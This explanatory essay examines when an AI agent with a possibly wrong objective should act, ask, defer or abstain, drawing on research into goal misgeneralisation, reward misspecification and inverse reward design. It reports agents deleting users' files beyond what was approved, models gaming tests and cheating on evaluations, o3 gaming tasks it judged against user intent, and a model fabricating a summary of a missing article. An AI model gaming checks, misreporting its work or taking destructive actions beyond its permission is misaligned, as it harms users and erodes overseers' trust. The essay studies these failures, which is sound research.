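# When an AI system should ask, defer or abstain because its objective may be wrong

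## The four options: act, ask, defer or abstain

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, booking tickets or moving a robot arm. Its principals are the people and organisations it acts for, whose preferences count in judging the result. An agent rarely has a full statement of what its principals want, so it forms an estimate, called the inferred objective, from its instruction, its training and any feedback on earlier work. This estimate can be incomplete or wrong, and sometimes the agent has evidence of this before it acts. It can then act anyway, ask a principal a question, defer by handing the decision over, or abstain by holding back.

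*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a toy example of how an inferred objective goes wrong. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past bookings. It assumes that she scores a flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. Both times, the only non-stop flight was a night flight, and she took it. The weights +1, −5 and +2 reproduce those two choices just as well. An assistant that uses these weights behaves as if Alice liked expensive night flights, and from the next list it picks the flight she would like least.

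### Who holds control afterwards

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out the old files in a folder. There is a 0.9 probability that they are all spare copies, in which case deleting them is worth +10 units of value to the user. There is a 0.1 probability that some are the only copies, in which case deleting them is worth −200. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The agent knows these figures but does not know which case it is in.

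If the agent acts, it deletes the files based on its inferred objective. If it asks, it puts a question to the user ("do you have these anywhere else?") and acts on the answer, but it still chooses what to remove and how. If it defers, it hands the decision to the user or another expert, and its own estimate of what the user wants no longer determines what happens to the files. If it abstains, it does not delete the files. Doing nothing is the simplest way to abstain, but it is not always an option. A self-driving car at speed, for example, needs something like a rule for pulling over. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, therefore defines abstaining more broadly as following a fallback policy, meaning behaviour known to be safe, even if it earns little reward.

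Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both begin with a message to a person, but they differ in what the agent can still do after the reply. The Indian Express's *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* relays an account by the venture capitalist Nick Davidov, who told Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. By his account, it then tried to rename a folder and deleted fifteen years of family photographs. The question and the answer were both sensible, but they covered only the temporary files, and the agent kept control over everything else.

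Davidov could begin restoring the photographs only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, treats reversal as depending on what the action left intact. Nobody can add a way to undo the action afterwards if the backups were deleted with the originals. The gap between +10 and −200 in the folder example has the same cause, since the same command tidies the folder if another copy exists and causes a permanent loss if none does.

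*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, similarly separates clarification from control. Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits to a plan, while control lets a person approve, veto or take over an action. The benchmark also includes feedback, by which a person corrects the agent's intermediate results. On this view, a request for binding approval, such as "may I delete these forty files?", is closer to deferring than to asking, because the person makes that one decision and the agent only carries it out.

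AI agents were handing control to people before language-model agents existed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, a system that served a research group at the University of Southern California for over six months. Each researcher had a software proxy, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals. Friday often could not tell whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could tell, but would not want to be interrupted all day. Earlier methods had given the agent one rigid choice, either to decide by itself or to transfer control and wait. Scerri and colleagues found that either option could fail badly in a team. The proxy might decide wrongly, and deferring did not guarantee a decision, because the user might never read the message, leaving everyone else waiting.

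Published papers define these options differently. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts a request for clarification as abstention. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) does the same when required information is missing. *AgentAtlas* (2026) lists six states: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. In Plaut's video-game experiments, "asking for help" gives a mentor control for the rest of the episode, which is deferring if the options are classified by who holds control afterwards. These differences matter when comparing results, because an agent with a high "abstention" score may only have asked good questions.

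### Silent, wrong, or right only in training

The simplest fault in an objective is that it does not cover the case at hand. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients, then encounters a vase once it is in use. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit everything the robot saw in training, so studying that data more carefully would not help. A case that the instructions and training leave unsettled is a specification gap.

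A misspecified objective covers the case but gives the wrong answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. It also describes an AI system with the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases, which it could fully achieve by eliminating all life. The paper compares the difficulty of specifying an objective to that of writing a contract. A watertight specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which nobody can do.

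Bengio and colleagues count under-specification as a common source of misspecification, so the two categories overlap in their usage. I think the boundary is soft, as "clear out the old files" shows. An agent that takes the phrase literally has a definite but wrong instruction to delete sole copies, while one that takes it as evidence of what the user wants can't tell from it whether to delete them. The distinction is still useful because an agent has a reason to ask only when it sees more than one plausible reading.

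The third fault appears only when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it, the best known in a platform game called CoinRun. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward. The agent started at the left of each level, had to get past obstacles and enemies, and earned 10 points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents dodged enemies and cleared gaps as capably as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through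 it all 114 times that it got there.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by what a system does in the new setting. The system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. They provisionally count a system as having a capability if quick tuning would bring it out. They do not claim that the system represents a goal internally or desires anything. Their definition also excludes failures of capability, such as when the researchers flipped one agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

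How much reward an agent earns is a practical way to tell a misgeneralised goal from a misspecified one. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct throughout, and an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing.

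The coffee robot and the CoinRun agent have the same shortage of evidence but differ in what happens next. A gap is information the agent lacks. An agent misgeneralises when it responds to a gap by settling on one of the goals that fit the evidence and pursuing it competently. A robot that registered three readings of the vase and stopped would have a gap but no misgeneralised goal. These experiments are weak evidence of how often trained systems misgeneralise, since Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

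### Why training and supervision leave the choice in place

Training on more varied cases may close the gaps before deployment. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere. So training need not include every case, because a little variety of the right kind can teach the intended goal. Plaut concedes that adding vases to the training data would likewise work for the robot.

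It is hard to know which kind of variety the training data needs. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but that didn't help because the coin's position was what mattered. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends, and keeps doing so after she has come to prefer video calls. There was no pandemic at any point in its training, and any training set has countless constants like this. Some changes also haven't happened yet, so no one can collect data on them.

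The agent cannot learn from training whether this user has another copy of the photographs in the folder of old files, because a training set cannot contain that fact about one person's disks. Training could teach the agent to look for backups or ask about them. That would help it choose among the four options, but it would not remove the need to choose.

An advantage of constant supervision is that it does not rely on the agent to notice a problem. A CoinRun agent heading for the wall may show no sign of doubt, but a person watching the screen would see the mistake at once. Experimental evidence also supports keeping people closely involved. Wu and colleagues tested five language models in six domains, including airline bookings and coding, and compared agents working alone with agents working in equal partnership with a human participant. Partnership recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that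 had failed when agents worked alone. In their example, a passenger wants the cheapest economy flights. The agent working alone rebooks the trip but keeps the business cabin, while the agent that checks the cabin gets it right.

Those figures are the best cases. Across the benchmark, Wu and colleagues report diminishing and sometimes negative returns from stronger human control. In the airline example, a human-led arrangement also reached the correct booking but took about 50% more turns than the partnership.

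Speed also limits what a supervisor can do. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, about a coding agent told to work on copies and leave the live files alone. During a clean-up, it followed folder links back to the live files and removed 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The objective was clear enough, but the agent's causal model, its account of what its actions would bring about, was wrong. A supervisor would have had less than two minutes to intervene, and would have needed to know that ordinary-looking folders were links.

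Plaut adds that supervising every action becomes impractical as the number of deployed agents grows, and that a second AI system used as the supervisor may also misgeneralise. He still thinks agents need people, since the robot has no other way to learn about the vase. He proposes that an agent call for help when it detects that a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, and behave cautiously until help comes. One person could then oversee many agents, provided that the agents call at the right moments. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings if people cannot at least partly supervise them. He expects commercial pressure to produce such deployments anyway, so he also studies agents that have no one to ask.

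## Why better planning can make a wrong objective more harmful

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes about what its actions will do. The coding agent that deleted a developer's live files could have left them alone if it had known where the folder links led. As agents improve, they will probably have less need to ask, defer or abstain to guard against errors like this one in their causal models. But a better causal model can make the outcome worse when the objective is wrong.

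### A good forecast with a bad score

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain this using an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent generates possible action sequences, predicts where each one leads, adds up the predicted reward along the way and takes the sequence with the highest total. PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2018, works roughly like this.

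An agent with a poor transition model acts incompetently in unfamiliar settings, and a better transition model would probably help. But if the agent's reward model is systematically biased, it gives high scores to bad plans. Improving the transition model does not correct that bias, and it makes the agent better at finding and carrying out the plans that the biased model favours. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the improvement could increase goal misgeneralisation.

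In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected keys competently, although there were too few boxes to use most of them. Better route-finding would only have helped it collect more unneeded keys.

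The argument applies most directly to agents with a separate reward model. Many trained networks do not have one, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much those networks plan towards internal goals.

Suppose a company tells an agent to raise the customer rating of its app. The agent can fix faults in the app, or it can hide the complaint form so that fewer unhappy customers are counted. The table shows how each action affects the rating and true value, meaning what the company cares about.

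| Action | Change in rating | Change in true value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the faults | +6 | +6 | 6 |
| Hide the complaint form | +9 | −5 | 2 |

Suppose a planner treats the rating as its goal, and its causal model lacks the link from the form to the rating. It predicts no gain from hiding the form and a gain of 6 points from fixing the faults. It therefore fixes the faults, but only because its model lacks that link. With the correct causal model and nothing else changed, it predicts a gain of 9 points from hiding the form, so it hides the form instead. True value then falls by 5 units rather than rising by 6, so the better planner leaves the company 11 units worse off than the first one did.

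A better causal model is not always harmful. If it had shown that one failing server caused most of the faults, and that replacing the server would raise both the rating and true value by 10, the company would have gained. The outcome depends on whether the new plan the agent rates highest is also good for its principals, and the argument includes no estimate of how often it is.

The harm also depends on how sure the agent is of its objective. Suppose the planner with the correct causal model assigns equal probability to the rating and true value being the real goal. Fixing the faults scores 6 under either goal. Hiding the form has an expected score of 2 (half of 9 plus half of −5), so the planner fixes the faults. If the planner instead assigns probability p to the rating, hiding the form has an expected score of 14p − 5, which exceeds 6 only when p is above 11/14, or about 79%. In this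 example, the harm therefore requires both good planning and high confidence in the wrong objective.

Doubt protects the company only if the planner counts true value among its candidate goals and knows that hiding the form would reduce true value by 5 units. The protection also depends on how the planner scales the goals against each other. If it counted every rating point as ten units, hiding the form would average 42.5 units and fixing the faults 33, so even odds would no longer protect the company.

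### Objectives that leave something out

The rating in this example omits the customers whose complaints nobody receives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when such an omission leaves a person worse off than before the agent started.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and this proxy is the robot's only connection to what the person wants. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

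Suppose an agent divides a support team's ten hours a day between answering customers and checking the answers. The day's value is the square root of the answering hours plus the square root of the checking hours, so the first hours of each are worth the most. The agent's objective includes only answering.

| Hours answering | Hours checking | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
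| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The team starts with two hours of answering. Moving three hours from checking to answering improves the day, because checking had more time than it needed. Moving six hours cancels the gain, and moving eight leaves the team worse off than at the start. An agent too weak to move more than three hours would only have helped.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If any were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by trading some of it for more of an attribute in the proxy. Their example is a recommender system whose designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best division sets all four at 5, for a total of 20.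 A system that maximises the sum of any two ends with about 7.07 for each of those two and 0 for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

How bad the result can get depends on the floor, the lowest value an omitted attribute can take. The support team's loss stops at 3.16 because nobody can check answers for fewer than zero hours. Where neglect can do more damage, the second theorem gives a stronger result. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of the proxy will end at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

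The theorem holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. This means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the person's utility stays at or above a given level. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. If the value of the support team's day were the sum of its hours, each hour moved would add as much value as it took away, and the total would stay at 10 however many hours the agent moved.

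Real agents often fall outside these assumptions. Many stop when a task is done, well before they have maximised the proxy, and some of what an instruction omits does not compete with what it mentions. Under the theorem's conditions, more optimisation must eventually cause harm, but a particular agent may never optimise that far.

The same model also supports returning to the principal: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, based on the current state of resources, the robot can produce value even under adversarial assumptions. The support team's manager could let the agent move three hours, then notice that checking was becoming scarce and add checking to the objective. This can work even if the agent has no doubt about its goal, as long as it lets the manager change that goal.

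An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy which rewards a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. In its example, reaching the true goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time, so the average reward is low. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 at the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never goes on to the true goal.

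### Why robust agents learn causes but not goals

The planner in the rating example became harmful once it learned that the form affects the rating. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned at least an approximate causal model of that environment. This is a reason to expect capable agents to learn links like the one between the form and the rating.

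Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. They measure its regret, here the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy. The environment then undergoes distribution shifts, which they model as interventions on its variables, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or moving every object in a scene by the same distance. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain.

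The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices alone. It considers an agent that chooses optimally after every shift, including random mixtures of interventions. As the proportions of a mixture change, the best decision switches at certain points. Richens and Everitt show that these points determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss some weak causal links. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret.

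One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. An AI system would need similar knowledge to do the same.

In the rating example, a robust agent would keep the rating high even as the company redesigns its complaint form and changes how complaints enter the score. To do this, it would almost certainly need to know how the form affects the rating. The first planner was harmless because it didn't know this, but an agent trained for robustness would learn it.

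This application goes a little beyond the proof. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Classifying an image meets that assumption, but hiding a form does not. They expect the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The original theorem also holds only for almost all environments, and an agent that handles fewer kinds of shift may learn only part of the causal model.

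The theorem gives no assurance about goals, because it takes the utility function as given and measures regret against it. If that function is the rating, an agent that hides the form has low regret and an excellent causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove, in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility defined over the same variables. They offer this as a possible explanation of how general competence could come from narrow training. It also means that an agent could use the same model to pursue either the company's real interests or the rating, and the model does not determine which.

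The proof recovers only the causes of the agent's own utility. Some customers may leave without complaining or giving a rating, and an agent that learned to maximise the rating does not need to know about them, even if it is optimal under every shift. Such an agent might later doubt its goal and still lack the −5 it needs to see why hiding the form is a mistake.

### Experiments with larger trained agents

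These arguments show that capability can make a wrong objective more harmful, but experiments are needed to test whether it does so in practice. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test on reinforcement learning agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that departed from the true reward in known ways, for instance by giving one consideration too little weight or by measuring traffic only near a junction. They trained agents on each proxy, increasing network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

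True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One traffic task was meant to shorten commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway kept moving, so average speed rose. The average commute also rose, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

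Network size is only a rough stand-in for planning ability, so Pan and colleagues also varied other factors. Longer training on a proxy reward in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, more precise control left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, better information about infections had a similar but slight effect.

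In the other four cases, larger networks did not reduce the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so both rewards rose. Greater ability did harm when the best plan under the proxy was a bad one, as in the rating example. The researchers built the misspecified rewards on purpose, so the count of five out of nine is little evidence of how often such harm occurs elsewhere.

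### Language-model agents that game their instructions

More recent studies test language-model agents for specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure by doing something that users or developers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to test for it. In one, which is close to the rating example, a model handles customer service for a start-up and is told to share a rating link at the end of every conversation. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model withheld the link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones. In other settings, a model could invent an answer to a task with no description or record an invalid sale to reach a quota. All the frontier models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed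 the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least.

In each of four pairs of models, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting.

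Some of the increase fits the planning argument, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to game it. But reinforcement learning may also make a model choose high-scoring actions more often, whatever the user wants, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better planning from that of a changed objective.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style data and programming tasks with shortcuts available. The rate at which models gamed the tasks by taking these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training consisted of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base but with different later training, had a rate of 0.6%. Models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Thaman suggests that their training restrains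 them only while an honest solution remains manageable.

An agent also has to discover that a shortcut exists. In the repeated games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often won and lost several games before they found the unintended route, and a model that had used it once was more likely to use it again. These models resemble the planner that changes its behaviour after learning one causal link. However, two of the five models never used the unintended route in these games.

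A recent case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tested in June. The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software for running agents. It counted as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy the task disallowed.

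GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

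OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation for the model, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Still, one model cannot establish a trend. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates, and that it designed its tests to measure capability rather than alignment. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

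Some evidence points the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. No model closed the gap. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only part of the variation.

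Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure gaming. They found deliberate cases, but a weak programmer could also pass the visible tests honestly and then fail to make the features work together. Some of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from ordinary programming skill. Users still get more reliable programs from the stronger models, so greater capability is a benefit here even though the objective is imperfect.

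Rates of cheating vary enormously with the test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites a rate of 76% from a benchmark that a model can pass only by cheating, while most of Thaman's models could complete their tasks honestly and rarely cheated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, considers it clear that models can game their objectives and treats whether they would do so under natural conditions as the open question. The evidence supports the claim that more capable agents can find and use faults in an objective that weaker agents miss, but how often they do so depends heavily on their training and on the task.

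### Whether understanding people solves the problem

The planner in the rating example has a lot of information about forms and ratings but uses none about what the company thinks. A language model that can predict the rating could surely also predict that the company would object to hiding the form. On this view, better models will also be better at inferring intentions and predicting when a question is worth asking.

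This argument has some support. Zhao and colleagues attribute the better results of stronger models partly to their skill at inferring what a specification was meant to achieve. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR also accepts that ignorance could explain older cases of reward hacking, such as game-playing agents that did not know how people meant the game to be played.

METR found that misunderstanding the user's intention no longer explains why some newer models game tasks. After OpenAI's o3 had produced a plan to game one task, the evaluators asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its gaming to be what the user wanted, so it did not always understand. Even when it did understand, that did not always stop it. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem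 as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference over 20 runs each, and most runs still began with a plan to game the task. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 gamed the task in 14 of 20 runs.

Gaming was far rarer on some other tasks. METR detected it in 0.7% of runs by an earlier version of o3 on one broad set of tasks. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat an artificial test as a puzzle where unusual solutions are welcome, and behave differently when it believes the stakes are real.

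*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates understanding from behaviour more directly. It scores how well a model can describe the gap between a test's scoring rule and the test's real goal, and compares that score with how often the model exploits the gap. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.10 for describing the gap and exploited it 8% of the time. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but exploited the gap 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that safety training partly restrained it. In this experiment, a model seemed to need some understanding of the gap to exploit it, but better understanding did not make exploitation inevitable.

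In the rating example, a planner can predict people's reactions accurately and still pursue the wrong objective. Its causal model can include the prediction that the company would object if the planner hid the form, but a planner that is certain the rating is its goal can give that objection no weight. It can also predict that the company would say no if asked, and that it would then have to fix the faults and get 6 rating points instead of 9. Asking would therefore lose it 3 points, and understanding people better would only make it more certain of that loss. A planner at even odds between the rating and true value can use the predicted objection as evidence about which of them is the goal.

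There is little direct evidence on whether better models foresee useful questions, because most of these experiments gave the agent nobody to consult. The nearest test is whether a model will choose an honest alternative when it has one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting a model decline a task it could not do, or telling it not to exploit particular features of the test, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing. After reading how its work would be scored, it made up a summary instead of reporting the empty file.

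## Representing what a specification leaves open

At even odds between the rating and true value, the planner in the rating example fixed the faults because doing so averaged 6, while hiding the complaint form averaged 2. A planner certain of a single goal that assigned the same two numbers would have made the same choice, so doubt protected the company only by changing the averages.

### When uncertainty makes no difference

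The same holds for any number of goals and for plans of any length. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give a short proof in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It determines how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. If v lists these expected visits and R lists the states' rewards, the policy's value is v·R, the sum of each state's reward times its expected visits. When R is uncertain, the expected value is E[v·R] = v·E[R], because v depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The ranking of policies therefore depends only on the average reward, E[R].

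In the folder example, deleting the files is worth −11 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200), so the agent leaves the folder alone, as it would if it knew deletion was worth exactly −11. If the probability of spare copies rises to 0.99, the average becomes +7.9, and the agent deletes the files as readily as if it were certain of that gain.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that this argument assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove that if someone will reveal the true reward later, a policy's value has two parts: the average reward it collects before the revelation, and its ability afterwards to achieve whichever objective turns out to be true. If the chance of a revelation is p at every step, the agent should score each state as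 (1 − p) times its average reward plus p times the average, over the candidate rewards, of the best value it could still reach from there. As the expected wait grows without limit, maximising the average reward becomes optimal.

Suppose the agent could also move the old files to a holding folder. This is worth 0 if some of them are the only copies. If they are all spare, it is worth 6 if they stay there for good and 9 if the user confirms the next day that they can go. With a 0.99 probability that all are spare, holding has an expected value of 5.94 if the user never replies and 8.91 if she does. Deletion has an expected value of 7.9, so the agent should delete the files if she won't reply and hold them if she will, even though its beliefs about the files are the same in both cases. An agent that maximises expected return will also look for such information when it can, as *Combining Reward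 Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes.

If an agent cannot learn more about its objective, its uncertainty affects its choice only when its decision rule is cautious. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns the rewards on a grid from an expert's behaviour and knows them all almost exactly, except for one tile's. When it plans with average rewards, it crosses that tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2. When the rule subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

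### The written objective as evidence

To wait for information or plan cautiously, a system needs some account of which objectives are still possible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives one from the objective the designer wrote down. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to cross dirt and grass to a target. She writes a reward that favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot meets lava, which she never thought about. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

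Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation about the true one, made with particular environments in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she would truly value in those environments. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a candidate true reward is

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(p)) / Z(w)

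| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The environment the designer had in mind, without any rewards |
| p | The weights in the reward she wrote, one for each feature, such as a type of terrain |
| w | A candidate for the true weights |
| f(p) | The features a robot following p would be expected to collect in M, such as the number of squares of each terrain |
| w·f(p) | The true value of that behaviour if w is correct |
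| β | How good the designer is at choosing rewards; at 0, her choice is no evidence |
| Z(w) | The sum of exp(β w·f(q)) over every reward q she could have written |
| P(w) | The probability of w before the robot sees the written reward |
| ∝ | "Is proportional to": the results are rescaled to add up to 1 |

Dividing by Z(w) compares the reward Alice wrote with the others she could have written. Without this division, the formula would favour any candidate that assigned high value to everything.

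Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each dirt square subtracts 1. Alice wrote a reward that sends the robot over six dirt squares, though she could have written one that sends it over six grass squares. The dirt route is worth 4. If the true weight on grass is −3, the grass route is worth −8. If the weight is +1, the grass route is worth 16, and Alice would have made a poor choice. With β at 0.1 and equal odds beforehand, the formula gives 77% to the candidate that penalises grass and 23% to the one that rewards it. With β at 1, it gives almost 100% to the candidate that penalises grass.

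Two candidates can agree about dirt and grass but give lava different weights, say 0 and −8. M contains no lava, so neither of Alice's possible rewards leads the robot over it. Both w·f(p) and Z(w) are therefore the same for the two candidates, and seeing her reward does not change their relative odds. Her leaving lava out is no evidence that lava is harmless, because a penalty for it would have made no difference in any situation she had in mind.

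Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps with 5% lava. The robot sampled candidate rewards from the formula and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The literal robot went to lava squares if they were closer, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

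Those tests gave the robot features that could identify lava. In harder tests, the robot had only raw observations and still avoided lava. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar terrains. The robot then had to find rewards defined on the raw observations that would explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to work out what the written reward left open.

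The exact calculation is practical only for the smallest problems, because Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The researchers therefore approximate it, in one version by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour in M. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes designers make random errors rather than systematic ones.

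Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their approach to how people interpret speech by considering what a speaker would have said if she had meant something else. An agent can read "Clear out the old files" in the same way, as a sensible instruction for the files the user was picturing. But the formula needs M, the cases the user had in mind, and a user who types one line rarely records them. The agent would have to guess, and if it wrongly assumes that she was thinking of sole copies, it will read her instruction as permission to delete them.

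### Three rules for the same candidates

Suppose the robot can go straight across four squares of unfamiliar terrain, take a longer route that crosses only one, or stay put. It considers two candidate objectives, one that treats the terrain as harmless and one that subtracts 8 for each square crossed. The robot gives the harmless candidate a probability of 0.9.

| Route | Value if harmless | Value if harmful | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
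|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | −22 | 6.8 | −22 | 22 |
| Longer route | 6 | −2 | 5.2 | −2 | 4 |
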